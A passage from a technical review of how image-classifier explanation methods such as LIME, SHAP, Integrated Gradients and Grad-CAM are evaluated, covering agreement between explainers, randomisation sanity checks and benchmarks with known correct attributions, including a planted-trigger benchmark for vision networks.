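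Large features also average out noise. Suppose two pixel maps share a signal with a variance of 1, and each has independent noise with a variance of 9. Their correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. If the signal is constant within patches of 100 pixels, averaging over each patch divides the noise variance by 100 and raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92.

Some pairs of explainers are more closely related than others. LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in how they weight the masked copies of the image. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use derivatives at different points, and only Integrated Gradients multiplies them by each pixel's difference from the reference image, $x_i - x'_i$. This factor can reverse the ranking of pixels even for a linear model, where both methods are exact. If two pixels have coefficients of 1 and 2 and differ from the reference by 3 and 1, SmoothGrad gives them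 scores of 1 and 2, while Integrated Gradients gives them 3 and 2.

Krishna and colleagues' tabular experiments suggest that this second difference is important. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad again disagreed strongly on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and a large number of features can't be the reason because COMPAS has only seven. Integrated Gradients agreed well with the product of gradient and input, and SmoothGrad agreed well with the plain gradient.

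The figures of 0.90 and 0.001 can't rank the four methods, because each measures agreement between two methods, and a low value doesn't show which of the two maps is wrong, or whether either is. The experiment also didn't compare LIME with Integrated Gradients on the same features. Sarpong and Commey say the study found median rank correlations below 0.5, but Krishna and colleagues report no such overall median, and a single figure would combine very different comparisons.

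LIME and KernelSHAP do not always agree closely. Grobrügge and colleagues compared six explainers on a vision transformer, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They set negative values to zero, thresholded the maps and closed the gaps in the scattered masks from gradient explainers. Closing these gaps can itself change how much the masks overlap. Explainers with similar algorithms again agreed most, but KernelSHAP's masks covered only 61% of the area that LIME highlighted. The network, the features and the measure all differed from those in the earlier study.

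People still tend to rank explanation methods when their explanations disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of differing explanations of predictions on the COMPAS dataset and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and the product of gradient and input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about as many concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

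### A reversed ranking on chest X-rays

The same measures can test stability by comparing one explainer's maps before and after a change to the network. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) did this for three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They first trained only the classification layers, then fine-tuned the rest, and compared the maps from the two stages. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so changes in accuracy could not affect the result.

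They repeated the comparison with two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ weights whole feature maps using higher-order gradients. The overlap figures use maps scaled from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.2, and the correlations are Pearson correlations of the unthresholded maps:

| Network | LayerCAM: overlap / correlation | Grad-CAM++: overlap / correlation |
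|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 / 0.220 | 0.643 / 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 / 0.368 | 0.690 / 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 / 0.403 | 0.383 / 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable with both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal. They conclude that anyone who makes a claim about stability must name the explainer or show that the claim holds for several.

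A larger problem is that, for each explainer, ranking the three networks by correlation reverses the order given by overlap. The choice of measure therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of explainer did, so a claim about stability should also name the measure.

Mask size may be part of the reason. At a low threshold, masks can cover most of the image, and large masks overlap even if they are unrelated. Two random masks that each cover half the image have an overlap of about 0.33. If each covers 80%, the overlap is about 0.67. Reporting the average mask size would show how much of a score like 0.777 is due to mask size. Fine-tuning changes the network and may change which evidence it uses, so low stability isn't necessarily a fault of the explainer.

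### Combining explainers that disagree

Some researchers respond to disagreement by merging several maps into one. Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested this in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (ESANN conference, April 2026), using ten explainers and two convolutional networks on ImageNet and three medical datasets. They averaged the pixel attributions within patches of 14 by 14 pixels and ranked the top 20 patches. A 224 by 224 photograph has 256 such patches, so two random top-20 lists would share fewer than two patches on average.

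The group combined the rankings with voting rules such as the Borda count, which gives each patch points according to its position in each ranking. They then masked the winning patches and scored the effect on classification. For the ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the best single explainer scored 0.34 on their fidelity measure, where lower is better. The combined rankings from all ten explainers scored between 0.35 and 0.39, depending on the voting rule.

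The voting rules assume that each explainer's ranking $\pi$ is a noisy copy of one correct ranking $\pi^*$, with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance $d$ between them:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how quickly it falls. Nobody knows the correct ranking, so Xu and colleagues used the combined ranking instead and kept only a subset of explainers whose distances from it fitted this pattern. The scores improved to between 0.30 and 0.32.

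This is some evidence that selecting explainers helps, but the gain may come from leaving out weak ones rather than from meeting the assumption. The gain also depends on the measure. The group's consistency score counts how often masking changes the prediction, and lower is again meant to be better. On this score, the selected combinations did worse (0.37 to 0.43) than the best single explainer (0.34).

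### Random maps, repeated runs and smoothing

Random maps can provide the lower reference point that an agreement score needs. They should be as coarse as the real maps, because a smooth map can easily outscore random pixels. Another control pairs one explainer's map of an image with the other explainer's map of a different image. If mismatched pairs agree nearly as well as matched ones, both explainers may just be highlighting the centre or another fixed region. Jia and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps would fail this check because they highlighted nearly the same corner for every wafer.

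Repeated runs of a single explainer help estimate the highest agreement score that another explainer can be expected to reach with it. LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, so a second run with another seed gives a somewhat different map. Suppose two runs of LIME correlate at 0.70 on average. A deterministic explainer that exactly matched LIME's noise-free result would correlate with a single run at about √0.70 = 0.84, if the noise in the runs is independent. A score of 0.80 between a deterministic explainer and a single LIME run would then be close to the maximum. Using more samples raises this maximum, so the number of samples belongs in the report.

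Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients give the same map every time, so for them the tester should vary the settings instead. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) counts differences between settings of one method as disagreement, as it does differences between methods. According to Sarpong and Commey, changing one setting, the reference, from zeros to the average input can reverse the sign of most Integrated Gradients contributions. Low agreement with another explainer is therefore hard to interpret unless both use the same reference.

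Smoothing can also change the scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that Grad-CAM and LIME may differ in consistency because Grad-CAM spreads similar values over large areas, or because LIME is noisier. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria in blood smears, the pixels where Integrated Gradients and SHAP agreed were scattered like noise. On one of the networks, Grad-CAM and its relative Score-CAM agreed in the centre of the parasite region and disagreed near its edge.

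The tester should compute agreement on the original maps and again after blurring both maps by the same amount, repeating this for several blur widths. If the score rises with blurring, the explainers may agree about regions and differ only in pixel noise. The tester should blur the random and mismatched maps in the same way. Blurred random maps still have an average correlation of zero, but the scores for single images vary much more because a heavily blurred map has only a few independent regions to compare.

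## What agreement and disagreement between explainers show

An agreement score measures how much two explainers' maps resemble each other. It measures one explainer's error only if the tester knows that the other explainer's map is correct.

### Approximation error and resemblance

With Shapley values, a tester can sometimes compute the correct map. Ten superpixels form 1,024 sets, so the tester can run the classifier on every set and work out the exact values. A program that estimates them from a sample of orders, with the same output and fill value, should reproduce them, and any difference is the program's error. In the two-pixel network, each order gives a pixel either 1 or 0 and the exact value is ½, so an estimate from $m$ random orders has a standard error of

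$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{m}}$$

This is 0.16 for 10 orders and 0.05 for 100.

Two methods that compute different quantities can still disagree however many samples are used. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, Shapley values split a total of 1 equally, while Integrated Gradients gives all of it to $x_1$. As the number of orders grows, the sampled Shapley values approach ½, and their distance from the Integrated Gradients values also approaches ½, even though both methods are correct. Repeating a comparison with more samples can therefore separate sampling error, which shrinks, from differences due to the definitions, the settings or a fault in the code.

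### The case against agreement as evaluation

Agreement as evaluation means grading an explainer by how closely its attributions match those of other explainers. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace on language models. They argued that attention weights are not explanations, partly because the weights correlate weakly with two simple attribution methods. Later papers presented closer agreement with explainers such as Integrated Gradients as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

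Neely and colleagues tested whether the established explainers agree with one another. They used five text datasets, two for judging the sentiment of film reviews and three for comparing pairs of sentences. On each dataset they trained a BiLSTM, which reads the words in sequence, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They explained 500 test examples per dataset and compared the rankings of all the words with Kendall's τ. These are the averages over the five datasets:

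| Pair of explainers | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The last two rows pair an explainer with a SHAP approximation derived from it, so Neely and colleagues left them out of their overall average τ, which was 0.27. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two explainers order a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all word pairs the same way, which is 63% for a τ of 0.27 and 55% for 0.11. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50% of pairs.

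Neely and colleagues take the low agreement on DistilBERT as evidence that agreement does not measure quality. If it did, at most one of these explainers could be close to ideal on that model, a conclusion they reject. But low agreement alone is not enough to settle this, because most of the explainers may be poor on transformers. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, so with agreement this low, at least one of them may often be far off. The study did not compute the exact values.

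A stronger argument in the paper doesn't depend on the experiment. Without a correct ranking to compare with, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. Suppose an established explainer's maps have a Pearson correlation of $q$ with the correct maps, and a new explainer's maps have a correlation of $r$ with the established ones. The new explainer's correlation with the correct maps can then lie anywhere in the range

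$$qr \pm \sqrt{(1-q^2)(1-r^2)}$$

If $q$ and $r$ are both 0.6, the range runs from −0.28 to 1. If both are 0.9, it runs from 0.62 to 1. Agreement is therefore informative only when the established explainer is already known to be accurate. Ranking explainers by agreement would also place a copy of the established explainer above a perfect one. With $q = 0.6$, the copy would score 1 and the perfect explainer would score 0.6.

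### One faithful ranking or several

Neely and colleagues also argue that a prediction may have several equally faithful rankings. This is clearest for features that hardly matter. Suppose two maps of 100 superpixels have the same top 10 in the same order but rank the other 90 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs of superpixels, 945 include a top superpixel and are in the same order in both maps. The other 4,005 agree half the time and cancel out on average, so τ is about 945/4,950 = 0.19. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar case with real explanations. Almost all the explainers highlighted the word "technically" in a sentence, yet their average τ was 0.01. Comparing only the top features reduces this problem, but the tester then has to choose how many to include.

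Rankings can also differ because the explainers define importance differently, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Once the tester fixes the output and the rules for handling absent features and dividing the credit, only one set of contributions is correct, and the ranking is unique apart from ties. It is therefore reasonable to assume that several rankings can be faithful to "importance" in general, but not to a fully specified quantity such as the Shapley value of each superpixel. For such a quantity, the exact value is a better standard than another explainer.

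The logical argument also applies to images, because the correct map for a trained image classifier is usually unknown too. The value of 0.27 does not carry over, because a photograph has far more pixels than a sentence has words, and neighbouring pixels show almost the same thing, so their exact ranking by importance means even less than it does for words. The correlations that Krishna and colleagues found on photographs also varied widely with the explainers and features.

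The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests instead of agreement. The 2022 paper adds that people should check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. This may help in choosing an explanation people can use, but using it to test faithfulness again confuses faithfulness with plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against.

### Agreement on a wrong map

Explainers that use the same algorithm can share its faults. In the table above, DeepLIFT's explanations for DistilBERT agree far more with Deep-SHAP's than with LIME's. Deep-SHAP uses DeepLIFT's rules, so if the rule for some layer is missing, both explanations are wrong in much the same way.

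A shared reference image has a similar effect. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all give 0 to the black gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so they agree perfectly, but none shows that the gap matters. Even when all three give a pixel a positive contribution, brightening it may not raise the output, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove for complete and linear methods.

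Explanation maps that mostly trace edges resemble one another. They may equally resemble the output of an edge detector, which never uses the classifier. Comparing more explainers of this kind would not show whether their maps depend on the classifier, but changing the classifier and checking whether the maps change can.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes such a test. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the maps. For a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. In a deep network, the tester can randomise the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, or one at a time, leaving the others intact. A second test compares the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't be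 showing what the network learned.

According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods in the 2018 study fully passed both tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, among the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the problem in 2020 with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. When they randomised its upper layers, the maps from guided backpropagation, some versions of LRP and several related methods barely changed.

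These methods modify the backward pass so that positive values accumulate from layer to layer. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and others that the resulting maps converge to a single pattern, regardless of the signal from the upper layers. For example, suppose each layer turns the credit $(a, b)$ of two neurons into $(2a+b,\; a+2b)$. Starting from (1, 0), three layers give (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13). Starting from (0, 1), they end at (13, 14). The first neuron starts with all of the credit in one case and none in the other, but ends with 52% and 48%.

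*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the task can confound comparisons between trained and untrained networks. If an image contains only a digit on a black background, both networks may produce maps of the digit because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps for a random network looked different. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, but accepts that an explanation must depend on the model.

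This result weakens the claim that the output of guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model at all. It doesn't refute the finding about upper layers, because networks trained for different tasks can also differ in their lower layers, and the method may be sensitive to those differences.

The test is easy to pass. Even a program that used the weights to seed random noise would pass. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a simple network for synthetic images, and every explainer it compared passed.

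Whether two sets of explanation maps appear to agree can also depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for pictures of clothes using two networks, one trained on clothes and the other on digits. The two sets of Integrated Gradients maps had a structural similarity of 0.69, which suggests that the maps barely depend on the training, but a rank correlation of about 0, which suggests that they depend on it completely.

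### Maps for the top two classes

An explainer can depend on the weights and still give nearly the same map for every class. The overlap test in *CASE* calculates what share of their top 5% of pixels the maps for an image's two most probable classes have in common. An explainer passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. The paper applies the test to correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using five relatives of CAM and its own method, also called CASE. It also masks the top 5% of pixels and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls:

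| Explainer | Networks on which it passes | Drop in confidence on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet | 0.136 |
| Ablation-CAM | DenseNet | 0.134 |
| LayerCAM | ConvNeXt, DenseNet | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ConvNeXt, DenseNet, VGG | 0.140 |
| Score-CAM | ConvNeXt, DenseNet, ResNet | 0.135 |
| CASE | all four | 0.141 |

On the ResNet-50, the explainers score almost the same on the removal test, although only CASE and Score-CAM pass the overlap test. Removing features that two classes share can lower the network's confidence as much as removing features that distinguish them. Two explainers may also agree closely because both find the object, even if neither shows why the network chose one class over the other.

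CASE has an advantage in the overlap test because it is designed to remove evidence that classes share. It takes the gradient for a class and subtracts the component along the average gradient of three classes the network often confuses with that class. The threshold is also lenient, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only 5%.

Whether a method passes depends on the layer as well as the explainer. All six methods pass on DenseNet when they use its last convolutional layer, and they also passed on five retrained copies of the network with CIFAR-100. Only CASE and Score-CAM pass when the methods use the final normalisation layer of the ImageNet network. Anyone claiming that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes therefore has to specify both the layer and the network.

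### Validating a metric by the ranking it gives

The same circularity can affect the metrics that researchers propose as alternatives to agreement. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *c-Eval*, keep the features that an explainer selects, often 10% of the pixels, and search for the smallest change to the rest of the image that alters the predicted class:

$$c(e) = \min_{\delta}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{with } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every feature } i \text{ in the explanation } e$$

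A larger value counts as better because it means the prediction is harder to change while the explanation stays intact. In one example, a LIME explanation scored 0.630 and a square in the centre of the image scored 0.615.

To validate the metric, Vu and colleagues checked whether it ranked explainers as earlier work suggested. They expected SHAP to beat LIME, partly because of Lundberg and Lee's experiments with people. On MNIST, they expected gradient saliency and guided backpropagation to do worse than DeepLIFT, based on a test in the paper that introduced DeepLIFT. The results on 1,000 digits and 700 photographs mostly matched these expectations.

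Agreement with earlier evaluations does not show that c-Eval measures faithfulness. If the earlier ranking is wrong, a metric that reproduces it is wrong too, and a correct metric would fail the validation. The experiments with people are also limited because people judge plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Vu and colleagues also offer evidence that isn't circular. For a linear classifier, they show that $c(e)$ is the distance to the nearest decision boundary when the features in $e$ cannot change. Suppose the predicted class's score is 0.5 above its rival's, and this lead changes by 3 per unit of the first pixel and by 4 per unit of the second. Keeping the first pixel fixed gives a distance of 0.5/4 = 0.125, and keeping the second fixed gives 0.5/3 = 0.167, so the second pixel gets the higher c-Eval score.

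The example also shows that c-Eval does not measure how much each pixel contributes to the lead. If the pixels have brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.2 and the reference is black, the first pixel contributes more (2.7 against 0.8). For a linear classifier, c-Eval gives higher scores to explanations that rank pixels by sensitivity, as the gradient does, and can give a low score to one that correctly ranks them by contribution.

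Another useful check is to compare versions of one explainer whose quality ranking is known independently of the metric. More samples bring LIME closer to its noise-free result, so its score on a sensible metric should usually improve. When Vu and colleagues increased LIME's samples from 100 to 1,000 and then 4,000 on a photograph with 100 superpixels, its c-Eval score rose. The score changed little between 4,000 and 10,000 samples. One image is weak evidence, but this check doesn't require knowing whether SHAP is better than LIME.

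### Consensus training and averaged maps

Some researchers try to increase agreement between explainers instead of using it to grade them. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks with an additional penalty when gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients disagreed. They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include. On a dataset of electricity prices, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

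Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value to check that the explanations had not become meaningless. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random feature in its top five 11.8% of the time after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. Random rankings would do so more than 98% of the time. For SmoothGrad on a banking dataset, consensus training reduced the rate from 43.1% to under 1%.

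This is the best evidence here that consensus can accompany better explanations, but the penalty changes the network, which may itself have come to rely less on the random features. The penalty also made the networks more nearly linear, and many explainers produce equivalent explanations for linear models. Linearity can't be the whole cause of the increased agreement, since another way of making the networks more linear barely improved agreement. The experiment doesn't show that agreement identifies the better explanation of an existing network, and it included no images.

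*Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie's 2025 summary of doctoral research, describes AGREE, a method that averages several explainers' attributions without changing the network. It gives more weight to attributions that change smoothly as the input moves towards a similar example. The weighted average and the plain average did best on infidelity, but Pirie gives no figures and considers the choice between the two trivial when the explainers are about equally robust. The result is therefore stronger evidence for averaging than for the weights.

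Some of that improvement is guaranteed. Infidelity is a squared error, so an average of $K$ maps can never do worse than the explainers do on average:

$$\text{INFD}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \phi^{(k)}\Big) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{INFD}\big(\phi^{(k)}\big)$$

Averaging several explainers' predictions can give a less accurate result than the best single explainer. If removing a region lowers the classifier's output by 0.4 and two explainers predict drops of 0.5 and 0.2, their average of 0.35 is closer than either prediction. If they predict 0.5 and 0.7, the average of 0.6 is less accurate than the first prediction. Averaging cancels errors only when they are in opposite directions, so it can't correct an error that all the explainers share.

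In a separate experiment on recognising pain in newborns, Pirie found that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients agreed better with maps of human attention when compared by facial region than when compared pixel by pixel. The experiment did not test AGREE. Agreement with human attention is evidence that an explanation is plausible.

Agreement is more useful for finding bugs, because in some cases theory requires it. For the linear model $2x_1 + 3x_2$, with input (1, 0.5) and a black reference, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP and occlusion must all give contributions of 2 and 1.5. If one of them doesn't, its settings or code are wrong. On a deep network, disagreement is only a reason to look further. Pirie reports, again without figures, that reducing disagreement can help detect false alerts in data from the oil and gas industry.

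### Consistency within and across architectures

Researchers sometimes use explanations to learn about the task itself, which requires different networks to give similar maps. In April 2026, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* tested whether they do, using human judgements of how authentic AI-generated images look. The study used 1,367 images and six pretrained networks. It froze each network and trained ten new output modules on it, with different random seeds and divisions of the images. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 to 0.63 with the human ratings, depending on the network.

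Within an architecture, the ten Grad-CAM maps of an image were very similar, with average correlations of 0.99 for four of the networks, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. LIME's correlations were 0.76 to 0.88. Correlations across architectures were much weaker, low to moderate for Grad-CAM and mostly low for LIME. They were close to zero for a form of occlusion with three patch sizes, except between VGG16 and VGG19, where the correlation was 0.35. For Grad-CAM and LIME, the study averaged the ten maps before comparing architectures, so differences between seeds can't explain much of the gap.

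The high consistency within architectures is less impressive because the frozen layers produced the same feature maps every time, and only the modules that took them as input varied. Retraining whole networks might have lowered the consistency. LIME's linear models also fitted the networks only moderately well, with average $R^2$ values of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

Disagreement across architectures doesn't show that the explainers failed, because the networks may rely on different evidence. The Grad-CAM maps for the two VGG networks were among the most consistent, but once the study controlled for ratings of image quality, the networks' predictions had almost no correlation with the authenticity ratings (0.01 and 0.03). The maps probably show what the networks used to judge image quality, and do little to explain why people found an image authentic.

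## Testing on images and models with a known correct attribution

If the tester knows the correct attribution in advance, a wrong map clearly reflects an error in the explainer. The tester can make images in which only certain pixels help with the task, plant a feature that the classifier learns to rely on, or build the classifier itself. These designs differ in how much the tester must assume about what the classifier learned.

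### Shapes on cluttered backgrounds

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built images that each show a filled or empty circle, square or triangle. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and are placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background does not indicate the class. The test images use scenes that do not appear in training.

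The group takes the shape's pixels as the correct answer. If $m$ is 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere, the score of a map $\phi$ is the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\phi\cdot m}{\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

A perfect map scores 1. If the shape covers 100 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, a map with the same value everywhere scores 0.04.

This design assumes that the classifier uses the whole shape and nothing else. Domeniconi and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the four networks in the study reached about 99% accuracy. High accuracy on new scenes is good evidence that the networks don't rely on the background, but it doesn't show which part of the shape they use. If a network recognises squares by their corners, and the corners make up a quarter of the shape's pixels, a perfectly faithful map scores only 0.5. The network may also use pixels inside the outline, because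 that is where an empty circle differs from a filled one.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a network trained on two images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other showed two round objects in similar positions. The network classified both images correctly. It was still always right when it saw only the objects near the edge, but with only the central objects it was right half the time, no better than guessing. A tester who had treated both objects as the correct attribution would have penalised a faithful explainer for leaving out the central one.

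### Birds with removable parts

Larger datasets can offer shortcuts too. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen at random from 2,592 possibilities. Because only 50 of these combinations are used, the chance that no other species shares a given bird's beak, tail and wings is about 80%. A network could then identify the species without using the eyes or feet.

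One of their tests allows for this. It lists every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species, and compares the parts an explainer highlights with the closest matching set. The test assumes only that a network that classifies the bird correctly uses at least one sufficient set. It can't determine which one, so an explainer can get a perfect score for highlighting a set the network doesn't use.

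Another test measures how much the network relies on each part of the bird. The program renders the same bird without one part, such as the beak, and records how far the logit falls. It then correlates the drops for all the parts with the attribution inside each part. This largely removes the distribution shift that affects other removal tests, because the new image has no grey patch or hole and the training set already contains birds with missing parts. For those training birds, every species that has all the remaining parts counts as a correct label.

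However, the drops are the correct answer for only one definition of importance. Hesse and colleagues assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, and they acknowledge that the real network may not work this way. If the parts interact, like the hull and sail in the earlier boat example, exact Shapley values can differ from the drops without being wrong. They also remove background objects one at a time and report how many removals lower the logit by less than 5%. This directly tests whether the network ignores the background, while the shapes dataset provides only indirect evidence through accuracy.

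### Planting a trigger

BackX, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, gives the classifier a feature it has to use. They add a trigger pattern to some training images, usually 10%, and relabel those images as one target class. The retrained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. Some triggers are visible patterns blended into the image, and others are invisible and differ from image to image.

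The design assumes that the trigger alone causes the change in the prediction. Yang and colleagues check this by comparing the retrained network with an ordinary one. These are the results for a visible trigger at half strength:

| Dataset | Triggered images assigned to the target class: ordinary / retrained | Accuracy on clean images: ordinary / retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% / 100% | 94.3% / 92.8% |
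| Traffic signs | 0.1% / 100% | 97.3% / 97.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% / 99.8% | 72.4% / 71.7% |

The trigger clearly controls the prediction, and the network works normally without it. This doesn't show that every pixel of the trigger matters, since the network may respond to only part of the pattern.

To test an explainer, the program takes the highest-scoring pixels of a triggered image and replaces them with the same pixels from the clean original. If the explainer ranks all the trigger's pixels first, this restores the clean image exactly, without any artificial fill. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the program replaced. A second measure uses the logit $f_t$ of the target class:

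$$\frac{f_t(\hat x) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde x) - f_t(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ the triggered one and $\hat x$ the partly restored one. If the target class's logit is 2 for the clean image, 12 with the trigger and 4 after the replacement, 20% of the trigger's effect remains. The benchmark also measures how far the original class's logit recovers, which reveals when an explainer has found pixels that only disrupt the target class.

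Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and their relatives generally did better than Grad-CAM and its relative FullGrad. The gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while the integration methods did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses adversarial images as references, located the trigger best. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a handicap here, and combining Grad-CAM with pixel-level gradients improved its results considerably. All nine explainers were better at lowering the target class's logit than at restoring the original class's.

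Surprisingly, more visible triggers were not easier for explainers to find. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a clear trigger without finely adjusting its weights. The network might also need only part of a clear trigger, in which case a faithful map would leave out the rest.

The study left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion as unreliable and slow. It also left out LRP and DeepLIFT because they violate axioms, including the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. This is unfortunate, because a test with known correct attributions could have shown how much such violations matter in practice.

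### Regions that cannot influence the output

Testers don't need to assume anything about what a model has learned if they cut the connection between an image region and the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele did this in the DiFull test, described in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arrange four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, pass each one separately through the network's convolutional layers, and give each its own classification layer. Only the top left photograph can then affect the top left prediction, so any attribution of that prediction to the other three is wrong.

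The photographs in the top left and bottom right show the same class. This arrangement reveals explainers that highlight every object of that class, whether or not the prediction depends on it. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct photograph, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients over the whole feature map. Suppose the feature map has one cell per photograph, with an activation of 1 for each of the two dogs and 0 for the other two photographs. The logit for the top left dog has a gradient of 1 in that dog's cell and 0 in the others, so the average is ¼. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by ¼, so it gives both dogs the same value and scores 0.5. LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell and scores 1. In the experiments, Grad-CAM and the other CAM methods that use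 one weight per feature map highlighted both objects.

RISE also did poorly, with good maps for only about half the images, because it assigns importance even to pixels that the classifier doesn't use. Occlusion did well, and gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect. The gradient methods are almost certain to pass this test, because the derivative of the output with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero.

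The same gradient methods did badly when the network received all four photographs together. At the pixel level, they placed nearly as much positive attribution outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of the attribution outside may be correct, because one dog's features can raise the logit for another breed.

An extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found similar results on larger networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. It added LRP, which also scored almost perfectly. But Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make LRP assign high values to pixels with no influence. They call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, because the test can't measure how well an explainer divides credit within the correct photograph.

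### Networks with weights set by hand

AttributionLab specifies the correct attribution for every pixel. In its main test, each image has four coloured patches on a dark grey background, and the task is to name the colour with the most pixels. Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand so that each logit is the number of pixels of one colour. Pixels of the most common colour should receive +1, pixels of the other three colours −1 and the background 0.

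The network recognises a colour with small circuits of ReLU units that compare whole numbers. The circuit

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 when $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ therefore gives 1 only when $x$ is 5. Three such circuits, one each for red, green and blue, identify an exact colour. The group also added channels that respond to any colour outside the dataset and disturb the counts, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images.

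They grade each map by precision, the share of its total attribution that lies on relevant pixels, and recall, the average size of the attributions on those pixels after scaling the largest to 1. An explainer passes if the harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, is at least 0.5:

| Explainer | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | black reference or fill | fail |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | true background colour | pass |
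| LIME | Felzenszwalb superpixels | fails |
| LIME | Quickshift superpixels | passes, but would fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | superpixels from Segment Anything, a neural network | passes, also at 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | ignoring signs | passes |
| DeepSHAP | positive or negative pixels separately | fails |
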